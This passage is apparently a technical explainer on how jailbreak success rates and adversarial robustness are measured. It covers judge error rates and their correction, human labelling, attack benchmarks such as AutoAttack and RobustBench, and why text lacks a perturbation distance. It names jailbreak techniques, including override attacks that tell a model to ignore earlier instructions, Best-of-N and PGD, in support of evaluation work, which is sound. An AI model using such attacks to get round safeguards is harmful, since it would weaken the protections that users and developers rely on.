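Two numbers describe how often a judge errs. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge flags. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, with one attempt per goal for simplicity. Out of $N$ responses, $\alpha N$ are real successes, and the judge flags $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha N$ of them. The other $(1-\alpha)N$ are harmless, and it flags $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)N$ of those. Adding the two and dividing by $N$ gives

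$$\text{expected measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

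The judge is equally accurate on both systems, but it misses more successful attacks on System A and raises more false alarms on System B, so B appears 14 points more vulnerable. Real judges also treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which both judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

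Whether a judge overstates or understates the success rate depends on how common real successes are. Timm and colleagues found that their ensemble had an FPR of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of real successes. With those error rates, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as about 39%. A true rate of 0.5% would be measured as about 2.7%, and about six in seven flagged responses would be false alarms. The same judge would therefore make a weak model look more robust than it is and a strong model look less robust. A measured rate below 1%, like many of those Anthropic reports, means little unless the judge's FPR is even lower or somebody has checked the flagged responses.

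Missed successes matter most when a report applies a threshold. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak "universal" if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in one domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. By the formula, a technique would have to actually succeed on about 98% of goals to reach a measured 75%. In biology the ensemble missed a third of real successes, so even a technique that always worked should reach only 67%. Ten techniques nevertheless passed the threshold in biology against Grok 4.3. Probably the ensemble misses fewer successes with some techniques than with others, or the 60 responses behind the biology figure were unrepresentative. Finding no universal jailbreak in biology is still weaker evidence of resistance than finding none in cybersecurity, where the ensemble missed 11% of successes.

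### Correcting the rate

If $m$ is the measured rate, solving the formula for the true rate gives

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

The corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50 for System B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

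The correction is impossible when TPR equals FPR, because the judge then flags harmless and harmful responses at the same rate. It is unreliable when the two are close, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If they differ by 0.1, a one-percentage-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

The correction also breaks down when the judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that detected about a fifth of the known failure patterns in agents that handle customers' transactions. If such a judge has a TPR of 0.2 and never raises a false alarm, the true failure rate is five times the measured one. But if the measured rate is zero, the corrected rate is also zero, even though failures may have occurred that the judge can't detect. The paper also cautions that its figure of a fifth is a share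 of patterns, while the formula needs the share of failing turns that the judge detects. A tester who corrects a rate per goal with error rates measured per attempt makes a similar mistake.

The MLCommons figures are a case where the correction fails outright. The benchmark's evaluator, an ensemble of language models, passed 16.4% of violating responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The measured success rate under attack was 18.65%. MLCommons does not apply the correction to these numbers, but anyone can:

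$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{0.1865 - 0.379}{0.836 - 0.379} \approx -0.42.$$

A success rate cannot be negative. There would be no contradiction if 37.9% were the share of *flagged* responses that were safe. However, Maple, Yucel and colleagues state that it is the share of non-violating responses judged violating, which is the FPR in the formula. A judge with that FPR would flag about 38% of responses from a system that never failed, twice the rate that MLCommons measured.

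The evaluator must therefore have behaved differently on the benchmark's responses than on the calibration set, the human-labelled responses used to measure its error rates. If it did better than guessing, its false positive rate on the benchmark was at most 18.65%. The calibration set's 859 responses came from only 15 original requests, compared with 264 in the benchmark, and included no examples of two of the attacks. The set may also have contained fewer plain refusals, which a judge rarely mistakes for harmful responses.

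MLCommons warns readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise, but considers the evaluator stable enough for comparisons between systems. The formula supports such comparisons if the evaluator's TPR and FPR are the same for both systems. The difference between their measured rates is then the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR), so it shrinks but keeps its sign. However, TPR and FPR could easily differ between systems that answer at different lengths or in unusual formats.

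### False alarms over many attempts

False alarms distort results far more when the tester makes many attempts, because one flagged response is enough for a goal to count as reached. Suppose a model never fails, but the judge independently flags 1% of its harmless responses. After 100 attempts per goal, the model appears to fail on 63% of goals. To keep that figure below 1%, the judge's false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. To confirm such a low rate by hand, a tester would have to check roughly 30,000 harmless responses and find no false alarms.

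In practice, false alarms may cluster on goals that are hard to judge and so affect fewer goals, but they can still account for most of the apparent successes. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that rely on many tries, almost all the flagged successes on the 20 hardest requests were false. These false successes made up about 1.4% of responses. At that rate, 100 independent tries would produce at least one false success on about three-quarters of those requests.

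A much easier check is to have a person read every flagged response before a goal counts as reached. In the 8,000-attempt coding test of Claude Opus 5, a person would have had to read about 45 responses. This check removes false alarms but does not catch successes that the judge missed.

### *A Coin Flip for Safety*

In March 2026, Leo Schwinn of the Technical University of Munich and his co-authors published *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which concludes, based on 6,642 human labels, that automated judges do little better than chance when they grade attacks.

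The researchers sent 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five attacks: repeated plain requests, GCG, PAIR, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to improve the attack, and Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 slightly garbled copies of a request. StrongReject then graded the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged.

The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired raters through Labelbox for the rest. Raters scored each response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The standard was not especially strict, since level 3 includes partial help with caveats and raters ignored whether harmful instructions would work. The researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

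People rated 1,437 of the responses that StrongReject scored as successes harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of those successes were real. The paper swaps the percentages, reporting 78% harmful and 22% harmless, and calls the split relatively balanced.

Schwinn and his co-authors then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 of the responses, split equally between harmful and harmless for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On plain requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The effect of the attack also depended on the model, so a single correction for each attack would not be enough.

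Changing the score at which a judge flags a response did not solve the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges also helped little, because when all but one misjudged a response, the remaining one tended to misjudge it too.

These errors changed the ranking of attacks. The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes thousands of attempts per request, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

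Multiplying by precision is only a partial correction, because it removes false alarms but does not restore missed successes. The result is $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha$ rather than the true rate $\alpha$. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges on 596 human-labelled responses. Three general-purpose language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but caught only 6% to 65% of the real successes. For the model that caught 6%, the rate corrected for precision would be 6% of the true rate.

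*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges only on responses that StrongReject had already flagged, so its title is broader than the experiment can support. Even a judge that is accurate overall, however, can get the success rate badly wrong. Suppose a log contains 10,000 responses, of which 9,000 are plain refusals that the judge always recognises. Of the other 1,000, 220 are harmful, and the judge flags half of the 1,000 at random. It is right on about 95% of the log, but only 110 or so of the 500 responses it flags are harmful, and it gives a success rate of 5% when the true rate is 2.2%.

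Mu found that some of the same judges performed much better. On 400 responses that included refusals, HarmBench's classifier agreed with people 88% of the time and JADES 92%. On a second set of 330 responses without refusals, JADES agreed 95% of the time, while calling every response a failure would have scored 78%. Some judges can evidently do better than guessing even when refusals are left out. But both sets are small, developers of the tested judges created them, and neither includes Best-of-N. The two studies are compatible if judges do well on ordinary responses and badly on the few that another judge has picked out of thousands for looking harmful.

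### Checking the judge

The most direct remedy is to label a sample of the log by hand, separately for each model and attack family. The sample has to include responses that the judge passed as safe, because any successful attacks it missed will be among them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a method for deciding which responses to label next.

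Measuring a judge's error rates precisely takes many labels. If a judge raises five false alarms on 100 harmless responses, its true FPR could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. Labelling 100 harmless and 100 harmful responses for each combination of four models and five attack families takes 4,000 labels, and there may not be enough harmful responses to label. Timm and colleagues labelled 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two models that were hardest to attack, and none was a real success. They therefore could not use the sample to estimate how many successes the ensemble would miss on those models. Researchers could use harmful responses from a weaker model instead, but only if the judge errs equally often on responses from the weaker and stronger models.

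Graded scores preserve distinctions that a yes-or-no verdict loses, such as the one between background information and working instructions, but people agree less about them. When nine reviewers rated the same 40 responses for MLCommons, their agreement on the final verdict was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. Their agreement on the graded scores was only 0.54 for Legitimization and 0.63 for Enablement. Different scores can lead to the same verdict, so the reviewers could agree that a response was a violation without agreeing why. A single reviewer labelled the remaining responses.

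Human raters also make mistakes, and a second rating can catch some of them. FAR.AI's raters labelled 600 responses and disagreed with the ensemble on 84. Reviewers then labelled those 84 again, without seeing the ensemble's verdict or the first label, and changed 18 of the labels. With the corrected labels, the ensemble's measured false positive rate fell from 2.9% to 2.3%, and the share of successes it missed fell from 28.5% to 23.6%. Hiding the earlier verdicts was sound, but re-rating only the disputed responses could only remove disagreements, not reveal responses that the ensemble and the first rater had both misjudged. Re-rating a random sample of the undisputed responses as well would have tested for such errors.

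Even careful raters disagree on some responses. Two people independently labelled the same 120 of FAR.AI's responses, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80. No judge can match both raters on a response that they label differently. If they disagree because the definition of success is vague, the tester can sharpen the definition or publish the success rate under both readings, but collecting more labels will not resolve the disagreement.

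## Robustness scores for classifiers: how far an input must be altered

The test set for an image classifier supplies the correct label for each picture, so a tester doesn't need a judge to decide whether an attack worked. Running the altered picture through the classifier shows whether the label changed. A successful attack is therefore hard to dispute, as long as the alteration was too small to change what the picture shows. A failed attack is less conclusive, because a better one might have succeeded.

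### Measuring the size of a change

CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten classes, stores each picture as 3,072 numbers: three colour values at each of 32 × 32 points. Testers usually scale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. An attack adds a list of changes $\delta$ to the picture $x$. The minimum distance of $x$ is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier $f$ return anything other than the correct label $y$:

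$$d^*(x) = \min_{\delta}\big\{\|\delta\|_p : f(x+\delta) \neq y\big\}.$$

If the classifier mislabels the original picture, the minimum distance is 0. The subscript $p$ stands for the way of measuring size. Four are common:

- ℓ0 counts how many numbers changed.
- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add the squares and take the square root.
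- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number.

Here are two ways of altering a tiny picture made of four numbers:

| Changes | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first alteration is smaller under ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the second is smaller under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. ℓ0 suits an attacker who can completely change a few pixels, and ℓ∞ suits one who can change the whole picture very slightly.

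The usual limits on changes to a CIFAR-10 image are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2. Under the ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker can change a single number by half its range or all of them by only about 2.3 steps each.

### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

The limit that a tester sets on the size of the change is the *perturbation budget*, written ε. *Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change within that budget. For $n$ inputs,

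$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[d^*(x_i) > \varepsilon\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 otherwise. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. Plotting $\rho$ against ε gives the *robustness curve*, which can only fall or stay level as ε grows.

Suppose a tester knows the exact minimum distances for ten pictures and two imaginary models, under ℓ∞ and in steps of 1/255:

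| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 24 |

Counting the distances above each budget gives points on the two curves:

| ε (steps) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
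| Model B | 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

The curves meet at 9 steps and then cross. At the usual budget of 8 steps, Model A is clearly better. Against an attacker with a budget of 12 steps, it fails on every picture, while Model B still classifies four correctly. A single typical distance doesn't show which model is more robust either, because Model A has the higher median (9.5 against 8) and Model B the higher mean (10 against 8). Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, complain that some papers report success at a fixed budget and others the median distance, which makes their results hard to compare. Robust accuracy is also an average over classes, and some classes can be much weaker than others.

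### Upper and lower bounds

In practice, testers don't know the exact distances. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, even for single-layer networks, so testers can only bound it from above or below.

An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distance. If it finds a change of 11 steps that fools Model A on picture 4, the minimum distance is at most 11 steps. The true minimum is 9, so a tester relying on this attack would wrongly count the picture as safe at a budget of 10. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a poor attack can make a classifier look stronger than it is but never weaker. A judge of a language model's responses, by contrast, can err in both directions.

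A certificate approaches the true value from below by proving that no change up to a certain size alters the label. A classifier calculates a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Let $g$ be the correct label's lead over a rival, and suppose that the lead cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of distance. After a change $\delta$ the lead is at least $g - L\|\delta\|$, so the rival cannot overtake as long as

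$$\|\delta\| < \frac{g}{L}.$$

With a lead of 2 and $L$ = 40, no change smaller than 0.05 can make this rival win. Repeating the calculation for every rival and taking the smallest result gives a certificate for the picture. If the certificate is 0.05 and an attack has found a harmful change of size 0.12, the minimum distance is between 0.05 and 0.12.

The number $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, is difficult to determine. An overestimate keeps the proof valid but shrinks the certificate. Croce and colleagues write that certificates often understate robustness considerably, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind, so their benchmark reports only upper bounds on robustness. Upper bounds are reasonable for ranking models, but they don't give an owner a guarantee.

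### Weak attacks and masked gradients

Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the picture would affect the classifier's error. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, a measure of how badly the classifier does on the correct label.
2. Move the picture a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
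3. If the total change now exceeds ε, pull the picture back to the nearest one within the budget.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the tester runs out of steps.

If the gradient is zero or points in the wrong direction, the search can't find a harmful change even when one exists. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) observes that defences built on it exploit weaknesses in particular attacks without removing the adversarial examples. A tester who suspects masking usually has to design a new attack for that one model, which takes time and skill.

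Gradient masking can happen by accident. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a CIFAR-10 classifier whose label scores were so far apart that almost every entry of the gradient rounded to zero. PGD rarely succeeded against it, so the model looked robust. Croce and Hein then divided all the scores by a constant, which restored the gradient and lowered the measured robust accuracy. This division cannot change any label, because the highest score stays the highest, so PGD had produced different robustness figures for classifiers that make identical decisions.

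Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that seven of the defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on masked gradients. Some included a step that gradients cannot pass through, such as rounding the input. Others behaved randomly, so a gradient computed from a single run was misleading.

### CLEVER, a score without an attack

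If scores depend on attacks and attacks are unreliable, a natural idea is to measure robustness without attacking at all. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed such a score under the name CLEVER. It estimates the certificate $g/L$ by sampling:

1. A program draws batches of random pictures within a radius $R$ of the original.
2. At each one it computes how steeply the correct label's lead changes.
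3. It keeps the steepest value from each batch.
4. It fits a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, and uses it to estimate the largest steepness, $\hat{L}$.
5. The score is $g/\hat{L}$, or $R$ if that is smaller, because the samples contain no information about what happens beyond the radius.

Weng and colleagues reported that CLEVER scores agreed well with the distances found by strong attacks. They also took it as evidence for CLEVER that networks with two published defences, one of them defensive distillation, received better scores.

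Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample is an undefended, fragile network with every number in the picture rounded before the network receives it. The output then stays constant within each rounding step and jumps at the edge. A random sample almost never hits an edge, so CLEVER measures a slope of zero and rates the network as extremely robust. The rounding can be as fine as the 255 steps of an ordinary digital picture, so it hardly affects what the network does.

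CLEVER's theory excludes sudden jumps, but Goodfellow showed that replacing them with very narrow ramps satisfies the theory and makes the score just as misleading. His more practical worry was that rounding inside a computer can flatten gradients by accident. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

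Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network works. These designers can ignore the rounding step when computing gradients, since the rounded picture is nearly the same as the original. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a large network. When the imagined attacker aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, the two masking steps no longer raised the average score, which was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with coarser colours and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

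This answers the staircase example only for a tester who already knows where the masking is. Goodfellow had accepted that such a tester might get reasonable estimates, and his point about silent failures still stands. The same reply lists defensive distillation among the masking methods that attackers can get around, so distillation's better score in the original paper supports CLEVER less than it first appeared to.

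Agreement with attacks is also a weak check. On a small CIFAR network, the average CLEVER score was 0.049 and the average distance found by attack was 0.264, so the score was below the attack distance, as a lower bound would be. But masked gradients can distort both results at once, and then a score well above the true minimum distance could still be below the attack distance. Even if 0.049 were a proven lower bound, the upper bound from the attack would be more than five times as large.

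CLEVER is still used as an estimate. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a widely used software library that includes CLEVER among its metrics, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) lists it as a way to estimate $L$. Work on the field's main benchmark instead aimed to make the attacks more reliable.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that runs without any tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One also uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled, which deals with the rounding problem described above. The third attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the picture. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the picture and keeps the ones that help. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.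 Each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and a version that used slightly more computation left only one exception. For 13 classifiers the drop was more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

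RobustBench turned the test into a public ranking with fixed data sets and attack budgets. A copy of its leaderboard from about late 2020 shows how wrong some earlier claims of robustness had been. Four proposed defences labelled at least 89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but less than 2% under attack with a budget of 8/255. An undefended model scored 94.78% on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack, while the best entry scored 91.10% and 65.87%.

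To keep the results reliable, Croce and colleagues excluded models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation while classifying. Standard attacks often fail on such models even though they are no more robust. A classifier's absence from the ranking therefore shows only that nobody has a dependable standard test for it, not that it is weak.

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of one entry that had passed the exclusions. The entry's designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then lowered the figure to 7.4%, which is still only an upper bound, by restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once. Square Attack had already done much better on this model than the gradient attacks, which should not happen if the gradients are useful. AutoAttack now warns the user whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy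 by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but it concentrates on robust models and lacks ordinary ones for comparison. The comparison matters to an owner because robust models tend to be less accurate. *VanillaBench* finds that recent models have narrowed the accuracy gap but not closed it, particularly on harder data sets. Someone choosing from the ranking alone may not notice how many unattacked pictures the top-ranked model gets wrong.

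### Faulty attack software

A sound attack can still give false reassurance if the software that runs it is faulty. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations on nine networks under the same limit on computation. They scored each implementation by its *optimality*, or how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks together.

To calculate it, AttackBench takes the smallest harmful change that any attack found for each picture. These distances form a combined curve, the attack frontier. Let $F$ be the area under the frontier, $U$ the area under the curve that one attack produces, $\rho(0)$ the ordinary accuracy, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Then

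$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - U}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - F}.$$

The score divides the area the attack removes by the area the best combination removes. If the frontier finds the exact distances for Model A in the example above, it reaches zero at 12 steps and the area under it is 8.0, so it removes 0.9 × 12 − 8.0 = 2.8. A weaker attack might need one step too many on each of the nine pictures that the model gets right. The area under its curve, up to 12 steps, would then be 8.8, so it would remove 2.0 and have an optimality of about 71%. At a budget of 8 steps, the frontier and the weaker attack give Model A the same robust accuracy of 70%. At 10 steps, the weaker attack gives 50% when the true figure is 30%, so a test at a single budget can miss a fault that is clear at another.

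In the largest discrepancy that Cinà and colleagues describe, one of the PGD variants in AutoAttack had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Other implementations crashed or mixed up the label numbering, and many libraries return the last change tried even if an earlier one was better. All of these faults tend to make the model look more robust than it is. The software and its settings can matter as much as the attack itself, so a report that names only the attack is incomplete.

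High optimality means only that an attack comes close to the best of the pool. If every attack in the pool misses the same harmful changes, the frontier misses them too.

### Rankings that depend on the budget

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that testers should replace fixed budgets with whole curves. Their pool contains seven attacks that search for the smallest harmful change, plus versions that start from random points or aim at particular wrong labels. They count each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. They ran a selection program on 17 defended models. The program repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack gains the most optimality per extra query, producing combinations that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture.

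They then tried the combinations on 13 defended models not used in the selection. With 12,000 queries, the combinations' optimality matched or exceeded AutoAttack's on all 13 models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. But the comparison uses a frontier built from the same pool as the combinations, and that pool does not include AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets.

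Robust accuracy at the usual budgets is a more neutral test, because each attack gives an upper bound on it and the smaller bound is always better. Under ℓ2, the new combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models, and for one ImageNet model they lowered robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, they matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. The attacks also differed in computation. AutoAttack used about 2,200 queries per picture on that ImageNet model, though the 4,000-query combination had already lowered robust accuracy to 16.8%.

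Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank all the models at ten different budgets. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. The most robust model at one budget is therefore often not the most robust at another, as with Models A and B.

Changes of rank can make small differences look large. At the usual ℓ∞ budget, the top two CIFAR-10 models differ by one picture in 1,000 under the 12,000-query combination. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that swapped places beyond the usual budget under ℓ∞. Much of the reordering probably happens at smaller budgets, where the ranking approaches a ranking by ordinary accuracy. An owner worried about attackers whose budget is slightly above 8/255 has less reason for concern than they might conclude from the headline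 numbers.

The tiers of queries are meant to save work. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting the new model, because more queries could only lower its curve further. The new model would therefore also lose the full test, but this doesn't prove that it is less robust. Both curves are upper bounds, and a stronger attack might lower the established model's curve more. A proof would need a certificate for the established model.

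### What an area under the curve leaves out

To get one ranking without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index. For each picture they take the largest minimum distance that any model in the pool achieves, as measured by their attacks. These distances form the curve of an imaginary best defender, the defence frontier. A model's index is

$$\text{DOI} = \frac{\text{area under the model's curve}}{\text{area under the defence frontier}}.$$

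The area has a simple meaning. Each of $n$ pictures adds $1/n$ to the height of the curve until ε reaches its minimum distance $d_i$. The area up to a budget $R$ is therefore

$$\int_0^R \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min(d_i, R).$$

In this index, $R$ is the point where the defence frontier reaches zero. No picture has a distance greater than $R$ on any model, so the minimum in the formula is always $d_i$ and the area is the model's average distance. Dividing by the frontier rescales every model by the same factor, so the index ranks models in the same order as their average minimum distance.

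In the example, the averages are 8.0 for Model A, 10.0 for Model B and 11.1 for the frontier. Model B therefore ranks higher, with an index of 0.90 against 0.72 for Model A. If the area stopped at 12 steps, Model A would rank higher, by 8.0 to 7.3. The ranking reverses at a range of 13.75 steps, so it depends on the choice of $R$ instead of the choice of ε.

There is also a hidden weighting. Any summary of the curve can be written as

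$$\int w(\varepsilon)\,\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

where the weight $w$ expresses how much each budget matters. Testing at 8/255 puts all the weight on one point. The area gives every budget up to the maximum the same weight, so a picture with a distance of 24 steps contributes eight times as much as one with a distance of 3. Few owners would choose these weights if someone asked them. If most attackers can make only small changes, Model B's very safe pictures don't make up for its very fragile ones.

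The effect also appears in the real results. A CIFAR-10 model trained to resist ℓ1 changes ranks 14th of 20 under ℓ2 at the usual budget, with 62.2% robust accuracy, but third by the index. Under ℓ∞, another model rises from third to first. Scionis and colleagues call the index stable because it barely changes between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, but this doesn't show that it stays stable when the range or the weights change. They acknowledge that readers can't tell from an area whether a model is strong against small changes or large ones, and they advise owners to look at the part of the curve that matters for their use.

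Large budgets can also alter a picture so much that its true label no longer applies. Croce and colleagues avoid this by using established values of ε that are small enough to preserve the label. The index has no such safeguard, because its range extends until the last picture is misclassified. Under ℓ∞, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier can identify what a grey square used to show. A program that answers "cat" to everything is an extreme case. No alteration changes its answer on cats, so its average distance is infinite and it scores better than every real classifier, even though its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 10%.

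Testers who use the index must still choose a measure, since each of the four has its own ranking. The CIFAR-10 model ranked first under ℓ∞ is 16th under ℓ2. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't fairly test models with masked gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this reason, and a tester who switches to the new combinations should probably keep Square Attack.

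Publishing a robustness curve with the usual budget marked on it would let owners apply their own weights. This takes little more work than publishing the index, because anyone who can calculate the area already has the distances.

### Why language models have no accepted distance

Croce and colleagues suggest that the principles of their benchmark should carry over to language, but say that this requires expertise in that field. The main obstacle is that a small change to a picture almost never changes its true label, and the same isn't true of text. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, and a model should answer only the first. Reversing every character in a request, as in Microsoft's bank-robbery example, alters almost the whole text but leaves the attacker's goal unchanged. Counting edited characters would rate the two questions as close and the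 reversed request as far from the original, which is the opposite of what a tester needs.

A tester could instead use a second model to turn each text into a list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists. The result would depend on that model, so two testers using different models could disagree about which of two attacks changed the text less.

Even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would need an original input to measure from. The attacker of an image classifier starts with a particular picture and tries to stay close to it. Someone trying to get dangerous instructions out of a language model can write any prompt of any length, with no reason to stay close to an existing one. Distance makes more sense when the attacker must keep an existing document looking normal, for instance when hiding instructions in an e-mail, but that is only one of many threats.

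How we measure the distance between pictures is also partly a convention. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient, and researchers have proposed measures closer to human perception. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of its pixel values, although a person would see the same scene. Researchers accept ℓp distances because they are easy to calculate and because changes within a small ℓp budget reliably preserve what the picture shows.

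For language models, the success rate at 1, 10 and 100 attempts plays a similar role to the robustness curve. But attempts are much less uniform than brightness steps. One may simply repeat the request, while another may take someone hours of work to adapt to the model's defences.

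## How test results become a table-shaped heatmap

Perturbation budgets run from small to large, so they can form the horizontal axis of a robustness curve. Because attack goals and attack families have no natural order, testers of language models usually use a table instead. How they build it can change the resulting heatmap even if the model stays the same.

### Choosing rows and columns

The most common heatmap has kinds of harm along one side and attack families along the other. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues classify harms and attack methods separately, because an attacker can use the same method for many harms and can also pursue a single harm in many ways. If one list contained both "fraud" and "role-play", a role-play request for help with fraud would fit both categories.

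*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a dashboard with two heatmaps. One plots harm against attack type, and the other plots attack type against "transform", meaning a change to the request such as encoding it or adding a persona. An engineer can use the second heatmap to see which transforms work, but it does not show which harms result.

Each attempt must go into exactly one cell. MLCommons assigns every attack to the category of its dominant mechanism. Harms need a similar rule, since a request to open a bank account with stolen personal data could count as fraud or as a privacy violation. A tester who decides such cases after seeing the verdicts can end up putting successes in whichever column they already suspect.

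In this invented example, each cell covers 40 attempts against model A. Override attacks tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and wrapper attacks ask for the harmful content inside a fixed format such as a form.

| Successes | Fraud | Privacy | Weapons | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
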